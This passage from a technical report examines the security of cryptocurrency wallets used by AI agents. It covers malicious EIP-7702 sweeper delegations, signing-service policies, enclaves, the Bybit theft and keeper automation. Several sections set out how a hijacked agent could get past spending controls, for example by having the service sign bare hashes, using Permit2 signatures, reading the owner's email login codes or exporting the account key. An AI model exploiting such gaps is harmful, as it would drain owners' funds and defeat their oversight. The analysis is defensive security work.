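| Delegations, October 2025 | 3,281,091 | 3,512,603 | 93.4% |
| Delegations, the other nine months | 1,387,118 | 3,167,895 | 43.8% |
| Transactions carrying delegations | 641,379 | 2,136,496 | 30.0% |
| Accounts | 607,694 | About 1.85 million | About 33% |

Li and colleagues also give a figure of "at least 78.92%" for October 2025 alone. It is consistent with the 93.4% that follows from their monthly counts, but much less precise. The October batches dominate the overall result. Across the ten months, attackers put up to 1,000 delegations in a single transaction.

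Attackers also delegated the same accounts repeatedly. One sweeper received 435,503 delegations from 6,131 accounts, or about 71 each. Li and colleagues say that more than 3.74 million distinct addresses delegated to the seven most popular sweepers, but that figure is the total number of delegations, and it is about twice the number of accounts in the whole study. The share of accounts, about a third, is the best guide to how many people the problem could affect, although one person can have many accounts.

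Huang and colleagues tie 63% of 3,664,166 authorisation transactions to malicious contracts. Although this is close to the 70% figure, the two probably count different things. Huang and colleagues treat each transaction as one upgraded account. Their Ethereum total of 262,986 is close to the number of transactions that Li and colleagues found over roughly the same weeks, but only about a third of the number of delegations. If so, the comparable share on Ethereum in the later study would be 30%. Both studies still find very large-scale abuse, and Huang and colleagues found that the most popular delegation contracts on BNB Smart Chain, Polygon and Base were all malicious.

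### Leaked keys and deceived owners

A thief can attach a sweeper by tricking the owner into signing a tuple or by using a stolen private key. The owner grants more than intended only in the first case.

Huang and colleagues assume that attackers can't steal private keys, and say that victims in the incidents they observed had typically visited phishing sites or copied transaction data from untrusted sources. Li and colleagues emphasise leaked keys much more. They checked 4,189 addresses whose keys other researchers had found exposed, and 4,081 had received malicious delegations. Those addresses account for only about 7% of the malicious delegations, however, so they don't show where the rest came from.

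The repeated delegations are better evidence. In 83.5% of cases, the account's next delegation after a malicious one was also malicious. Nobody can reuse a tuple on the same network, so each new delegation needs a new signature. An attacker with the private key could keep producing signatures, but one who had only tricked the owner once could not. Leaked keys therefore probably explain most of the malicious delegations. They may explain a smaller share of the affected accounts, because this evidence doesn't exist for accounts with only one malicious delegation.

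In 2025, Unchained reported an early estimate from Wintermute, a cryptocurrency trading firm, that more than 90% of EIP-7702 delegations were linked to copied contracts aimed at wallets with compromised keys. The attack still needs a signature from the account's key, so Blockworks objected to headlines that presented EIP-7702 as an extraordinary new danger. However, a thief who already has the key can sign without any wallet warning the owner.

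Such a thief could also empty the account with ordinary transactions. A sweeper automates this by taking new ether in the same transaction that delivers it, before the owner or a rival thief can move it. Most of the 4.67 million delegations are therefore better explained by earlier key theft than by owners misunderstanding a permission request.

Li and colleagues report that 603,487 of the 607,694 affected accounts still pointed at a sweeper after their last recorded delegation. They describe this as a lack of response by victims, but many owners may have abandoned their accounts, and clearing the code achieves little while a thief still has the key. Although 4,959 accounts cleared the code at some point, only 4,207 were free of a known sweeper at the end, so at least 752 must have received a sweeper again after clearing it.

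### How much money the attackers took

Li and colleagues observed little theft relative to the number of delegations. Attackers took 122.98 ether from 5,745 accounts, fewer than 1% of the accounts that had delegated to a sweeper. A single payment of 11.9 ether made up almost a tenth of the total. The attackers spent at most 48.14 ether on delegation fees and 0.47 on deploying contracts, so they made a profit of at least 74 ether over ten months.

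The number of attacks can also mislead, because one account was involved in 5,735 of the 20,443 transactions. Its private key was public, and it held about 3,482 USDT, a stablecoin, which the issuer had frozen. People who hoped to take the USDT sent ether to the account to pay for gas, and competing attackers kept attaching their own sweepers to intercept the ether. On 14 February 2026, another account triggered 462 attacks within nine hours, probably as a test. Together, these attacks moved less than 0.0015 ether.

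The total is a minimum because it covers only incoming ether on Ethereum. Huang and colleagues estimate losses of about $2.36 million on seven networks, but their figure includes two other kinds of attack. In one, attackers upgraded their own accounts to get past contracts that wrongly assumed a key account couldn't run code. The other was the kind that hit the CSM contracts.

Qi and colleagues report much larger thefts in a pilot study of more than 150,000 authorisation and execution events and 26,000 victim addresses. The largest loss by a single victim was over 3,300 ether, and the two worst-hit collections of non-fungible tokens each lost more than 1,000 items. Their data cover several networks and more kinds of theft, which could explain part of the difference.

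The pilot's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. The contracts responsible for the largest losses took a little over 400 ether each, so the 3,300 ether would have to be spread across many contracts. It also reports that one contract received more than 1.2 million authorisations, several times the number of events in the whole dataset. The pilot supports the claim that thefts go beyond incoming ether, but its loss totals need independent confirmation.

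### Proposed defences and their costs

Wallets can refuse to attach code to an account unless it is on a list of audited contracts. In the forum discussion of EIP-7702 (Buterin et al.), one participant suggested that wallets share such a list, since each contract needs to be deployed only once. The same participant argued that a wallet has no real right to block an owner who wants something else. A strict list also delays new wallet designs and gives its maintainers considerable power. It helps against phishing, but a thief with the private key can bypass it by using different software.

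Li and colleagues recommend that wallets always show whether an account has code attached, warn about known sweepers and offer a button that clears the code. These measures take owners little effort, but the warnings will lag behind the attackers, who deployed all 508 contracts for less than half an ether. Some sweepers also let the attacker change the receiving address, which makes any list of thieves' addresses less reliable. The button helps owners who signed a malicious authorisation tuple but still have sole control of the key. Owners whose key has leaked need to move their remaining assets to a new account and tell regular senders to stop using the old one.

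Qi and colleagues propose stronger restrictions, under which tuples would carry an expiry date or work only once, and nodes would reject a chain identifier of zero unless the tuple contained extra data tying it to a network. An expiry date would limit how long a forgotten delegation stayed dangerous, but a legitimate wallet could lose its spending rules and session keys when its delegation expired. Without the zero identifier, owners would have to sign separately for each network.

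Two of their other suggestions would cause serious problems for agents. One is "foreground-only" delegation, in which the attached code runs only for transactions the user starts in the wallet. This would stop an attacker from triggering a malicious contract, but it would also stop an agent from using a session key while the owner is away. The other is for bundlers to reject requests that target an upgraded key account. Read literally, that rule would block legitimate upgraded accounts as well.

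The Ethereum proposal to let wallet code disable an account's original key would make a later leak of that key much less harmful. Disabling the key is irreversible, however, so an owner whose wallet code had a serious bug could no longer use the key to escape it. The new instruction also requires no signature when it runs, so malicious code that an owner had attached by mistake could disable the key, and the owner could then never sign the authorization to remove the code.

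## Signing policies enforced outside the blockchain

A dangerous allowance or authorisation tuple does no harm until someone signs it. A signing service can check the request first and refuse to sign, even for an ordinary key account. The agent holds only a credential for requesting signatures, so anyone who steals it should get only the signatures that the service's policy allows.

### From a request to a signature

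Suppose the lending agent asks a signing service to sign its deposit of 5,000 USDC into Pool B. In MetaMask's reference design, *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025), the agent's software signs each request with an "agent key", which is separate from the account key that controls the money. The service checks this signature to confirm who sent the request and that nobody has altered it.

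The service then decodes the transaction to find the function, the recipient and the amount. It can apply a policy only to what it can read. Coinbase's *Policy Engine* lists hash signing as an operation that a policy can accept or reject, but for end users' wallets it offers no criteria for judging the hash. A hash doesn't reveal the transaction behind it, so if the policy accepts hash signing, a hijacked agent can prepare a transfer to a thief, calculate its hash and have the service sign that. The signature is valid even though the service never checked the transfer against its rules on addresses and amounts.

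Next, the service simulates the transaction on a copy of the ledger. For the deposit, the account should lose 5,000 USDC and gain the same amount of credit in Pool B. Simulation can expose a harmful call packed inside a harmless-looking one. However, the result applies only to that copy of the ledger. The price may move before the real transaction runs, or the pool's operators may replace its code. An attacker can also write a contract that runs harmlessly whenever the block details look like a simulator's.

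Many services also look for known scams. MetaMask's agent wallet uses threat scanning from the security firm Blockaid, according to MetaMask's *Architecture*.

The service then applies the owner's policy. According to *Policy engine*, by the digital-asset custody company Cobo, the service allows the request, denies it or holds it for the owner to decide. If the service holds the request, the agent receives an identifier and can check back for the decision. Once the request passes, the service signs the transaction and either returns the signature or submits the transaction itself.

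The order of the rules may matter, because two versions of Coinbase's documentation describe it differently. In one version, the first matching rule applies. If one rule accepts payments up to one ether and a later rule rejects payments to a certain address, a payment of 0.5 ether to that address goes through. In the other version, the payment fails because any matching reject rule takes priority, except that an accept rule for a whole project can override a reject rule for a single account. Owners can avoid most of this uncertainty by putting reject rules first and at project level. Both versions reject a request that matches no rule.

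### Threshold signing

An intruder who breaks into an ordinary server may be able to copy any key stored there. Threshold signing prevents this by dividing the signing power among several parties, so no single computer holds the key.

For example, a secret key of 7 (real keys have up to 78 digits) can be split among three parties using a random slope of 5, which gives the line 7 + 5x. The parties receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. Any two of them can work out the slope and follow the line back to 7 at x = 0. One party alone learns nothing about the key, because in the full method the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed prime number, so every possible key fits some line through that party's point.

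In threshold signing, the parties never put the key back together. An ordinary Ethereum signature contains a number s, calculated as follows:

s = k⁻¹ × (h + r × d) mod n

Here h is the hash of the transaction, d is the private key, k is a fresh secret number, r is derived from k, and n is a fixed prime. No party may learn d or k, so the parties have to multiply secrets that none of them knows, which takes several rounds of messages. MetaMask reports that signing takes 4 to 5 seconds when five computers share a key, and chose a different method for its agent wallets partly for this reason.

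On the blockchain, the result looks like a signature from a single key. When a smart account requires several signatures, by contrast, the ledger shows which keys approved the transaction.

Threshold signing protects the key from theft, but it doesn't necessarily stop bad requests. If every party automatically signs whatever the agent requests, an attacker who hijacks the agent can get any transaction signed. To prevent this, at least one party whose signature is required must check each request against a policy that the agent can't change.

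### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that hardware isolates from the rest. The signing key stays whole, but only code inside the TEE can use it. Coinbase's *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* describes moving from an earlier service based on multi-party signing to one based on TEEs.

Coinbase rents its TEEs, called Nitro Enclaves, from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Coinbase's *Security* explains that an enclave has no permanent storage, no external network connection and no way for administrators to log in. Requests enter and signatures leave through one local channel. The enclave decrypts the private key internally and never releases it unencrypted.

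The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that includes a hash of the code in the enclave. An outsider can compare that hash with the hash of published code. A match shows which program is running, but the program may still have bugs. The owner also has to trust the hardware's isolation, which researchers have broken in several kinds of TEE.

The enclave's isolation also makes some limits harder to enforce. A daily cap needs a running total, but an enclave without permanent storage must keep that total elsewhere. Unless the enclave can detect old data, an attacker who controls that storage could reset the total to zero by restoring a copy from before the day's spending. A contract's running total doesn't have this weakness, because every node keeps it as part of the ledger. Prices and simulation results must also come from outside the enclave, so a signing policy that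 uses them is only as reliable as the computers that supply them.

### Agent wallets from Coinbase, MetaMask and Circle

Coinbase and MetaMask keep agents' keys in TEEs. Circle, which issues USDC, uses threshold signing with two key shares, both needed to sign.

| | Coinbase | MetaMask | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key | Coinbase, in enclaves | MetaMask, in a TEE, or the owner's own machine | Two parties hold one share each, and the agent sees neither |
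| Who can change the limits | The owner, in the wallet's interface; on the developer platform, any API key with permission to manage policies | The owner, who must separately approve a higher spending limit or a looser mode | The owner |
| What a hijacked agent can still do | Spend up to the payment and session caps | Trade and pay within the approved lists and daily limit | Spend up to the limit, which is 100 USDC a month by default |

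Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* calls the wallet "self-custody", although the private keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure. The owner sets a maximum for each payment and for each session. Coinbase's *FAQ* gives $0.05 and $5 as examples. With those limits, a hijacked agent could make 100 payments of $0.05 before reaching the session cap. If the agent could start a new session by itself, it could spend another $5.

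Coinbase's developer platform supports more detailed policies. One sample policy allows transactions of up to one ether to a listed address, but it doesn't cap their number or total value. Developers also need to keep the permission to manage policies away from the agent, because if the agent's server stores an API key with that permission, an intruder can loosen the policy and then steal the funds.

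MetaMask's *Trading modes* describes two modes that owners can choose between. Guard Mode restricts the agent to approved networks, contracts and recipients, and applies a rolling 24-hour spending limit. Anything outside these rules needs the owner's approval. Beast Mode removes these restrictions and the spending limit, and asks for approval only when a scanner flags a transaction as malicious or risky. A hijacked agent in Beast Mode could therefore send the whole balance to a new address that the scanner hasn't flagged. Switching to Beast Mode requires the owner's approval, while switching back to Guard Mode takes effect immediately.

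Guard Mode's spending limit also has gaps. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* says that the limit doesn't count signatures for Permit2, a shared contract that lets applications withdraw tokens using signed permits. A hijacked agent could therefore sign away tokens without using up its daily limit, unless another check caught it. MetaMask also adds a transaction to the 24-hour total only after submitting it. If an agent with a $1,000 limit and no earlier spending requests three $400 payments at once, all three could pass unless the service reserves part of the limit for each pending request.

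These protections depend on MetaMask holding the key. An owner can instead supply the wallet's recovery phrase, which MetaMask's software reads from an environment variable on the owner's machine. An agent that can read that variable can recreate the private key and ignore every policy.

Circle's spending limits cover only USDC and the euro stablecoin EURC, so an owner who keeps other tokens in the wallet also needs address rules. Circle recommends a list of approved contracts on every blockchain the agent uses. The rules don't work on test networks, so owners can't test them with worthless tokens.

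An agent that can read its owner's email can undermine these policies. Circle sends a login code to the owner's email address and warns that an agent with access to the inbox can log in and "perform all wallet operations". Coinbase's *Authenticating with the Agentic Wallet* tells an agent that has access to email to authenticate the wallet itself. Coinbase says that agents can't change their spending limits, but an agent that receives the owner's login codes may be able to reach the same settings as the owner. Many people want an assistant that reads their email, so agents with access to both a wallet and its owner's inbox are likely to be common. Using a separate email address for the wallet that the agent can't read avoids the problem.

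The MetaMask reference design has a similar weakness. The agent key can authenticate a request to export the account key and decrypt the copy that comes back. It can also authorise its own replacement. Unless the policy blocked both operations, an attacker who stole the agent key could export the account key or lock out the real agent. Owners who use this design should require a separate credential for both operations.

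### What Bybit's approvers signed

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion in ether and related tokens from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a Safe smart account that required several people's signatures, and its staff believed they were approving a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet.

Bybit hired two security firms, Sygnia and Verichains, to investigate. Both traced the attack to the Safe website that the staff used to prepare and sign transactions. Two days before the theft, the attackers had altered a JavaScript file that Safe stored on AWS. The altered code activated only for Bybit's account and one other address, which probably belonged to the attackers. It replaced the transaction sent for signing while the page still showed the original. Sygnia found no sign that the attackers had broken into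 Bybit's own systems.

Three people signed the replacement transaction, a delegatecall that ran the attackers' contract inside Bybit's account. The contract's function had the same name as an ordinary token transfer, but it overwrote the stored address of the account's code. From then on, the account ran code that let the attackers withdraw everything. About two minutes after the transaction, the attackers put a clean copy of the file back on the website.

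Requiring three signatures gave Bybit little protection because all three signers relied on the same website. A signer could have caught the substituted transaction by calculating the expected transaction's hash on a separate system and comparing it with the hash on the signing device. A policy that rejected delegatecalls to unknown contracts would also have stopped the theft, provided it ran outside the website and checked the exact data being signed.

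An agent wallet can fail in the same way if the owner relies on the agent's description of a transaction. MetaMask shows details of a flagged transaction in both its command-line output and the approval request. An attacker who controls the agent's machine could change the command-line output, so the owner should read the details in the approval request. The service should produce those details from the same bytes it will sign.

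### When to ask the owner

Asking the owner about every transaction is tedious, so services usually set a threshold. With Cobo's *Spend limits*, a transfer above the threshold waits for the owner's review, and smaller ones proceed automatically if they pass the other limits.

Suppose the threshold is 500 USDC. A hijacked agent can send 499 USDC a hundred times, for a total of 49,900 USDC, without asking for approval. Adding a rolling limit of 2,000 USDC per 24 hours cuts this to four transfers a day, or 1,996 USDC, but that still adds up to 59,880 USDC over 30 days. A further 30-day limit of 10,000 USDC would stop the agent after 20 transfers. Cobo lets an owner combine limits over one hour, 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days.

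When Cobo denies a transfer, the reply includes the current total, the limit and when more of the limit will become available. An agent working as intended can use this information to choose between waiting and making a smaller payment, but a hijacked agent can use it to work out exactly how much it can take and when to try again.

Lower thresholds catch more bad payments but produce more approval requests. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is malicious. The owner would see a malicious request about every 20 days, after roughly a thousand harmless ones. By then, many people would be approving without reading. An owner who gets two requests a week has a much better chance of noticing a malicious one.

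The timing of a request can also encourage a poor decision. MetaMask asks the owner to set a spending limit at the first transaction, and again when a transaction would exceed the current limit. Both times, a purchase is waiting, so the owner has a reason to choose a limit high enough to let it through. If the owner raises the limit from $1,000 to $5,000 for one purchase, the agent may be able to spend $5,000 the next day as well. Approving a single exception would be safer.

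Requiring the owner's approval works best for rare actions with lasting effects, such as adding a new recipient, granting an unlimited allowance or changing the policy itself. It works badly for urgent actions such as repaying a loan, because the agent may lose the collateral while the owner sleeps. The owner should therefore authorise repayments in advance, to a fixed lending pool and up to a maximum amount.

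### Signing services compared with contracts

A signing service can use rules that would be expensive or impossible in a contract. For example, if an agent swaps 10 USDC for ether and later swaps the ether for DAI, MetaMask counts $20 towards the daily limit. A contract would need a price feed to enforce this cap on turnover in both directions. The service can also keep a full record of the last 24 hours cheaply, and update its list of scams every few minutes.

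Its predictions are weaker than a contract's check of the actual result, because the service can't stop a trade once it has signed.

A signing service can offer more privacy than a smart contract. Anyone can read a contract's limits, including a rival trader who wants to know when an agent will have to stop buying. A service can keep its policy secret, but outsiders then can't confirm that the service follows it. Attestation helps them confirm this only if someone can inspect the enclave's code and the rules loaded into it.

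A signing service also adds another point of failure. Allen and colleagues point out that Bitcoin has run for well over a decade without a major outage, though some other blockchains have had repeated ones. If a signing service fails while a loan is close to liquidation, the agent can't repay even though the blockchain is running normally. With two-share signing, losing either share also prevents the agent from repaying until someone restores it.

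The owner must also trust the provider. *Powering programmable crypto wallets at Coinbase with AWS Nitro Enclaves* (Jayakumaran) names denial of service and loss of funds after a compromise as the main risks of handing control to a third party. Enclaves reduce the second risk but don't prevent a provider from refusing to sign. Coinbase screens every transfer against US sanctions lists and blocks matches before they reach the blockchain. Businesses may need this screening, but a false match could stop an owner from moving money through the service. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes the wallet operator as one link in a chain of delegation that also includes the model, the data providers and the cloud. A fault in any of these can lead to a transaction outside the owner's mandate.

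### Combining a service with a contract

The two kinds of limit fail for different reasons, which is a strong reason to use both. The service should hold a session key rather than the owner key. For the lending agent, the contract could restrict that session key to Pools A and B and to 5,000 USDC a week. The service could then check current interest rates, simulate each deposit and ask the owner about anything unusual.

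If an intruder takes over the service, the contract still limits the loss to that week's 5,000 USDC, assuming the owner notices before the next week begins. If the contract's permission has a gap, such as a missing condition on who receives a withdrawal, the service may refuse a bad request. During an outage, the owner can use the owner key, stored elsewhere, to repay a loan or install a new session key.

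This arrangement fails if the service holds the original key of an upgraded key account, because that key can bypass the contract's limits. Owners also have to update two sets of rules when the agent starts using a new pool, and a mistake in either one can block a legitimate deposit.

### Automation and Consensys's advice to NIST

Some companies claim that a wallet makes an AI agent autonomous by letting it earn and spend money on its own. Allen and colleagues argue that this confuses two meanings of the word. In AI research, an autonomous agent acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. In blockchain research, an autonomous program is one that others can't easily tamper with or shut down. A wallet provides neither kind of autonomy, because it doesn't make the agent more intelligent or prevent its operator from switching off the server.

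On one view, a wallet provides automation by letting the agent trade and pay without a person approving each step. Ordinary financial services can offer this too. Blockchains may still have an advantage in treating payments from people and software the same way, although an agent loses part of that advantage when its signing service decides which payments to block.

How much control the owner keeps depends on who holds the key. On 9 March 2026, Consensys, the company behind MetaMask, made this point in a letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had asked for advice on securing AI agents. Consensys urged NIST to distinguish agents with unrestricted custody of a key from agents that act through revocable delegations with set limits.

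The distinction between delegating permission and sharing a key is sound, because an owner can revoke a delegation but can't cancel a key that the agent has copied. However, signing services don't fit fully into either category. An agent that uses MetaMask's server wallet doesn't hold the key, but the key may have full control of the account, with only the service's policy restricting its use. Guidance based on this distinction should therefore also address who could bypass the limits, including the provider.

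Consensys has a commercial interest in what the guidance says. Its summary of the letter names MetaMask Smart Accounts and the company's delegation tools among the building blocks for safe agents, so guidance that favoured delegation could bring it customers. Consensys also argues that rules written without input from open-source developers would suit only large, integrated platforms, some of which compete with it. Unrestricted keys are risky regardless of this interest, but that doesn't establish that Consensys's products are the best remedy.

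Most organisations that responded to NIST's request for information wanted it to extend its existing security frameworks to cover agents, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). NIST could add the distinction between keys and delegations to those frameworks without endorsing any particular wallet.

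## Automated triggers and repeated transactions

A smart contract can't start a transaction, so a rule such as "sell one ether if the price falls below $2,800" does nothing until the owner, an agent or a keeper calls the contract, either directly or through another contract. A keeper is an outside program that sends a transaction when a stated condition becomes true.

### How a keeper runs a job

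Chainlink, a network of independently run computers best known for supplying price data to DeFi, built a widely used keeper service called Chainlink Automation. Chainlink scheduled the last version to shut down on 31 July 2026, but its design is still a good guide to how keepers work.

The owner deploys a contract containing the rule and registers it as a job. Chainlink's *Register a Custom Logic Upkeep* lists the settings, including a gas limit, a starting balance in Chainlink's LINK token and optional data for the check. The contract also needs authority over the owner's assets, for example as an executor module in a smart account.

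According to Chainlink's *Automation Interfaces*, the network's nodes then test the condition at every block by running the contract's checkUpkeep function off the blockchain, which uses no gas. The function returns yes or no, along with data for the transaction. Other jobs run on a schedule or when a contract records a particular event.

When the conditions for running a job are met, the nodes in an automation network agree on which jobs to run and sign a report. Chainlink's *Automation Architecture* explains that a registry contract verifies the report before the job runs, and that the network can keep working when some nodes fail. If the transaction doesn't enter a block soon, the node replaces it with one that offers a higher gas price.

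The transaction calls the job's performUpkeep function. The price may have recovered since the nodes' check, so Chainlink advises developers to test the condition again at the start of this function. For the one-ether rule, the contract would read the price again and revert if it was back above $2,800.

Afterwards, the registry deducts a fee from the job's LINK balance. The fee covers the gas plus a percentage for the node operators. Chainlink's *Automation Billing and Costs* uses 70% in an example from the Polygon network. Its formula applies the percentage only to the job's own gas, which gives about 0.0067 LINK, but the example also applies it to the registry's overhead, which gives 0.0081 LINK.

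The minimum balance matters more to most owners, because the network won't run a job whose balance is below it. The minimum rises with the current gas price, so a sudden increase could disable a job that had enough LINK the day before, possibly in the middle of a market crash.

### Who can start the job, and for how long

A job's contract should also check who is calling it. Chainlink warns that anyone can call performUpkeep unless the contract accepts calls only from the job's own forwarder, a contract that passes on the network's calls. Rechecking the condition limits the harm, but an outsider could still choose exactly when a trade happens and move the price just before it.

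Chainlink's contract for scheduled jobs had this weakness. Chainlink recommends replacing any scheduled job deployed before 11 December 2025, because third parties could trigger the old version. A call with too little gas could also move the timer forward without running the job's function, so a weekly loan repayment could be missed even though the timer showed that it had run.

Chainlink Automation's successor, the Chainlink Runtime Environment (CRE), moves the check into ordinary code that can also fetch data from websites. The network signs a report of the result, and a forwarder contract verifies the signatures before calling the owner's contract. The migration template includes a general-purpose receiver that can pass calls to other contracts. Chainlink advises owners to restrict it to known targets and functions, for the same reasons as for restricting an agent's session key.

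A keeper can also stop running. Chainlink announced interruptions to Automation of 4, 8 and 24 hours in July 2026, before the service's final closure. KeeperHub's *Migrate from Gelato Functions* gives 31 March 2026 as the closing date for the automation platform of Gelato, another large keeper service. KeeperHub competes for Gelato's customers, but it correctly warns that contracts that accept calls only from Gelato's addresses need new permissions before another keeper can run them. An owner should remove the old address at the same time, since it would otherwise keep its authority.

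### Fixed rules, signed orders and agents that choose

A keeper can act on a fixed rule while the owner is away. The owner can also sign a conditional order for outside traders to fill, or have an event trigger an agent that chooses what to do.

| | Fixed rule run by a keeper | Signed conditional order | Agent woken by an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner fixes in advance | The condition, the action and its size | The tokens, amount, minimum price, recipient and expiry | The event and the outer limits of the agent's permission |
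| Who chooses the moment | The keeper, once the condition is true | Any trader who can fill the order at a profit | The agent, after the event |
| What stays open | The price, unless the rule sets a minimum | Who fills the order, and when | Whether to act, and how |
| Who sends the transaction | The keeper | The trader | The agent or a relay |

On exchanges such as CoW Protocol and UniswapX, an owner can sign an order to sell, for example, one ether for at least 3,200 USDC before Friday. Signing costs no gas, and the exchange's contract rejects any attempt to pay less. If the market price rises far enough, a trader can buy the ether from the owner, sell it elsewhere and keep the difference. Competition among traders may give the owner a better price, but nobody has to fill the order.

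A stop-loss order, which sells after the price falls, needs more than a minimum sale price. If ether trades at $3,000 and the owner signs an order to sell one ether for at least 2,700 USDC, a trader would fill it immediately. The contract must therefore also check a price feed and block the sale until the price falls below the owner's threshold. This makes the order depend on price data, which an ordinary limit order does not need.

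Waking an agent allows a more flexible response. After a sharp price fall, the agent could repay part of a loan, add collateral or decide that the price is wrong and wait. The owner gives up control over which of these happens, and the agent needs a permission broad enough for all of them.

This flexibility doesn't always improve results. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two groups of agents that their own laboratory ran. One group traded perpetuals, contracts that follow an asset's price without an expiry date, on the exchange Hyperliquid. The agents woke on schedules of 15 minutes to four hours, or on triggers they had set themselves. Of 6,400 closed positions, 43.2% had been at least 3% ahead at some point within 24 hours, yet 49.3% of those closed at a loss. A fixed pair of exit rules, one for gains and one for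 losses, would have improved results by 0.39 percentage points per position.

Most of these accounts used simulated money, and the simulation charged no slippage, so the improvement could be smaller in a real market. The finding still supports a mixed design in which an agent chooses when to enter a trade and a keeper applies the exit rules.

### Late and manipulated prices

Many price feeds publish a new price only after the market has moved by a set percentage or a set time has passed. A keeper that checks such a feed at every block may be reading the same outdated price repeatedly. Contracts can reject a price that is too old, but then a stop-loss won't run while the feed is down.

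Reading the price from an exchange pool avoids this delay but lets an attacker set off the trigger. For example, suppose the earlier pool holds 100 ether and 300,000 USDC, and a rule sells five ether when the pool's price drops below $2,900. An attacker sells two ether to the pool for about 5,882 USDC, which lowers the price to about $2,884. The condition is now true, so the keeper sells the owner's five ether. The attacker then buys back two ether for about 5,340 USDC and makes about 542 USDC, ignoring fees. Rechecking the condition in the contract doesn't help if the attacker's first trade is still affecting the price.

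A price feed from outside the pool can also be wrong. On 26 November 2020, the price of the stablecoin DAI rose to about $1.30 on the exchange Coinbase Pro, although it traded closer to a dollar elsewhere. The lending protocol Compound relied on the Coinbase Pro price, so it valued DAI loans about 30% higher. Liquidators closed roughly $89 million of positions. The borrowers lost less than that because liquidation also cancelled their debts, but they paid a penalty for a shortfall caused mainly by the faulty price.

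Combining prices from several exchanges makes this kind of error less likely. An owner can also require two feeds to agree before a large sale, but will miss some sales when the feeds differ.

### Congestion and competing traders

Keepers are most useful when prices move quickly, but many other people are also trying to send transactions then. The best-known failure happened on 12 March 2020, when ether lost more than 40% of its value within a day and gas prices rose sharply. MakerDAO, the lending system behind DAI, relied on keepers to bid for the collateral of failed loans. Many of their transactions got stuck because they offered too little for gas, and some keepers ran out of DAI. With so little competition, a few bidders won auctions with bids of zero and took about $8.3 million of ether. Borrowers who expected to recover what remained of their collateral after their debt and a penalty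 received nothing from those auctions.

Chainlink partly addresses this problem by raising the gas price on a stuck transaction. This doesn't help when funds run short, and the owner's gas limit and LINK balance still restrict what the keeper can spend.

Even without congestion, other traders can change the order of transactions, as in the sandwich attack described earlier. A keeper's job is particularly exposed because its rule is usually public, so anyone can run the same check and prepare for the trade before the keeper sends it. Sending the transaction through a private route therefore hides less than it would for an unexpected trade.

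Even without a sandwich attack, a keeper can lose a race to a liquidator. For example, liquidators might be able to close a loan of 20,000 USDC against ten ether when ether falls below $2,500, and the owner might have a keeper repay part of the loan at $2,700. The keeper has time to act if the price falls gradually, but if a single update takes the feed from $2,720 to $2,480, the repayment and the liquidation become possible at the same moment, and whichever transaction comes first in the block succeeds. A liquidator can offer most of its expected profit to get ahead. A higher repayment threshold makes this race less likely, but the keeper will then repay some loans that were never in danger.

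### Conditions that remain true after the trade

The rule that sells five ether below $2,900 could also sell repeatedly when the owner wanted only one sale. Each sale lowers the pool's price, so the condition is still true afterwards, and a contract that keeps no record of the first sale can sell again. The sequence below starts after an outsider sells two ether and assumes no other trades.

| Sale | USDC received for five ether | Pool price afterwards |
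|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,744 | $2,620 |
| 2 | 12,517 | $2,392 |
| 3 | 11,447 | $2,192 |
| 10 | 6,713 | $1,298 |

After ten sales, the account has sold 50 ether for about 96,700 USDC, an average of $1,935 per ether. In practice, other traders would buy the cheap ether and push the price back up between sales. That would reduce the loss on each sale, but it wouldn't end the loop if the wider market was also below $2,900.

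Chainlink warns developers about this general problem and says that a job must change the contract's records so that the check no longer triggers the same work. Here, the contract should mark the order as complete in the same transaction as the sale. If a rule should run more than once, the owner can set a separate price for resetting it. For example, the rule might trigger a sale below $2,900 and reset only when the price has risen above $3,100.

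An agent that moves deposits between pools can also end up moving the same money back and forth. Suppose Pool A pays 4.0% and Pool B, which is small, pays 4.2%. The agent moves its deposit to Pool B, which lowers Pool B's rate to 3.9%, so on its next run it moves the money back. Pool B's rate then recovers and the cycle repeats. Every move costs gas, even though each one follows the owner's instruction to use the better-paying pool. The agent can avoid this by estimating what the rate will be after its deposit, and the owner can require a minimum rate improvement for each move and a minimum time between moves.

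### One lost reply and two swaps

A communication failure can also cause a repeated transaction. An agent decides to sell one ether to the original pool, and its software signs the swap with nonce 41. A node receives the transaction, but the connection drops before the node's reply arrives. The software has no confirmation that the node received the swap, so it tries again.

| What the software does next | Nonce | Result |
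|---|---|---|
| Sends the same signed bytes | 41 | One swap |
| Signs the swap again with a higher fee | 41 | One swap, because only one transaction can use nonce 41 |
| Asks for the next free nonce and signs the swap again | 42 | Two swaps |
| Sends a new UserOperation from a smart account, using a different nonce queue | First number in the new queue | Two swaps |

The nonce doesn't identify the decision behind a transaction, so a transaction signed again with a new nonce looks like a new request. The new nonce may even depend on which node the software queries. A node that has received the pending swap may return 42 as the next nonce, while one that hasn't returns 41.

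In the last two cases, the first ether sells for about 2,970 USDC and the second for about 2,912. A fixed minimum of 2,950 USDC would block the second swap, but only until other traders raised the pool's price again.

The safest way to handle a lost reply is to save the signed transaction before sending it. If no reply arrives, the software looks for that transaction on the blockchain and, if it isn't there, sends the same bytes again. Many web tools retry failed requests automatically, which does little harm when the request only reads a weather forecast. A tool that signs and sends payments shouldn't do this by default.

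The owner's account can add protection that doesn't depend on the agent's software:

- With a unique order identifier, the contract records each identifier when the swap succeeds and rejects any later call that uses it, whatever the nonce. Ordinary code should create the identifier once, when the agent makes the decision. If the model writes a new one for each attempt, the contract can't recognise the duplicate.
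- A limit of one call stops every later swap under that permission. This suits a single task but not an agent that trades every day.
- A cooling-off period rejects another swap too soon after the last one. Chainlink's sample code for CRE sets a minimum of one hour between reports. The duplicate can still go through if the software keeps trying for longer than that, and the delay can also block an urgent repayment.

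A cap per period would limit the total loss from duplicates without identifying them, so an identifier and a cap work well together.

### Payments that fail and then succeed

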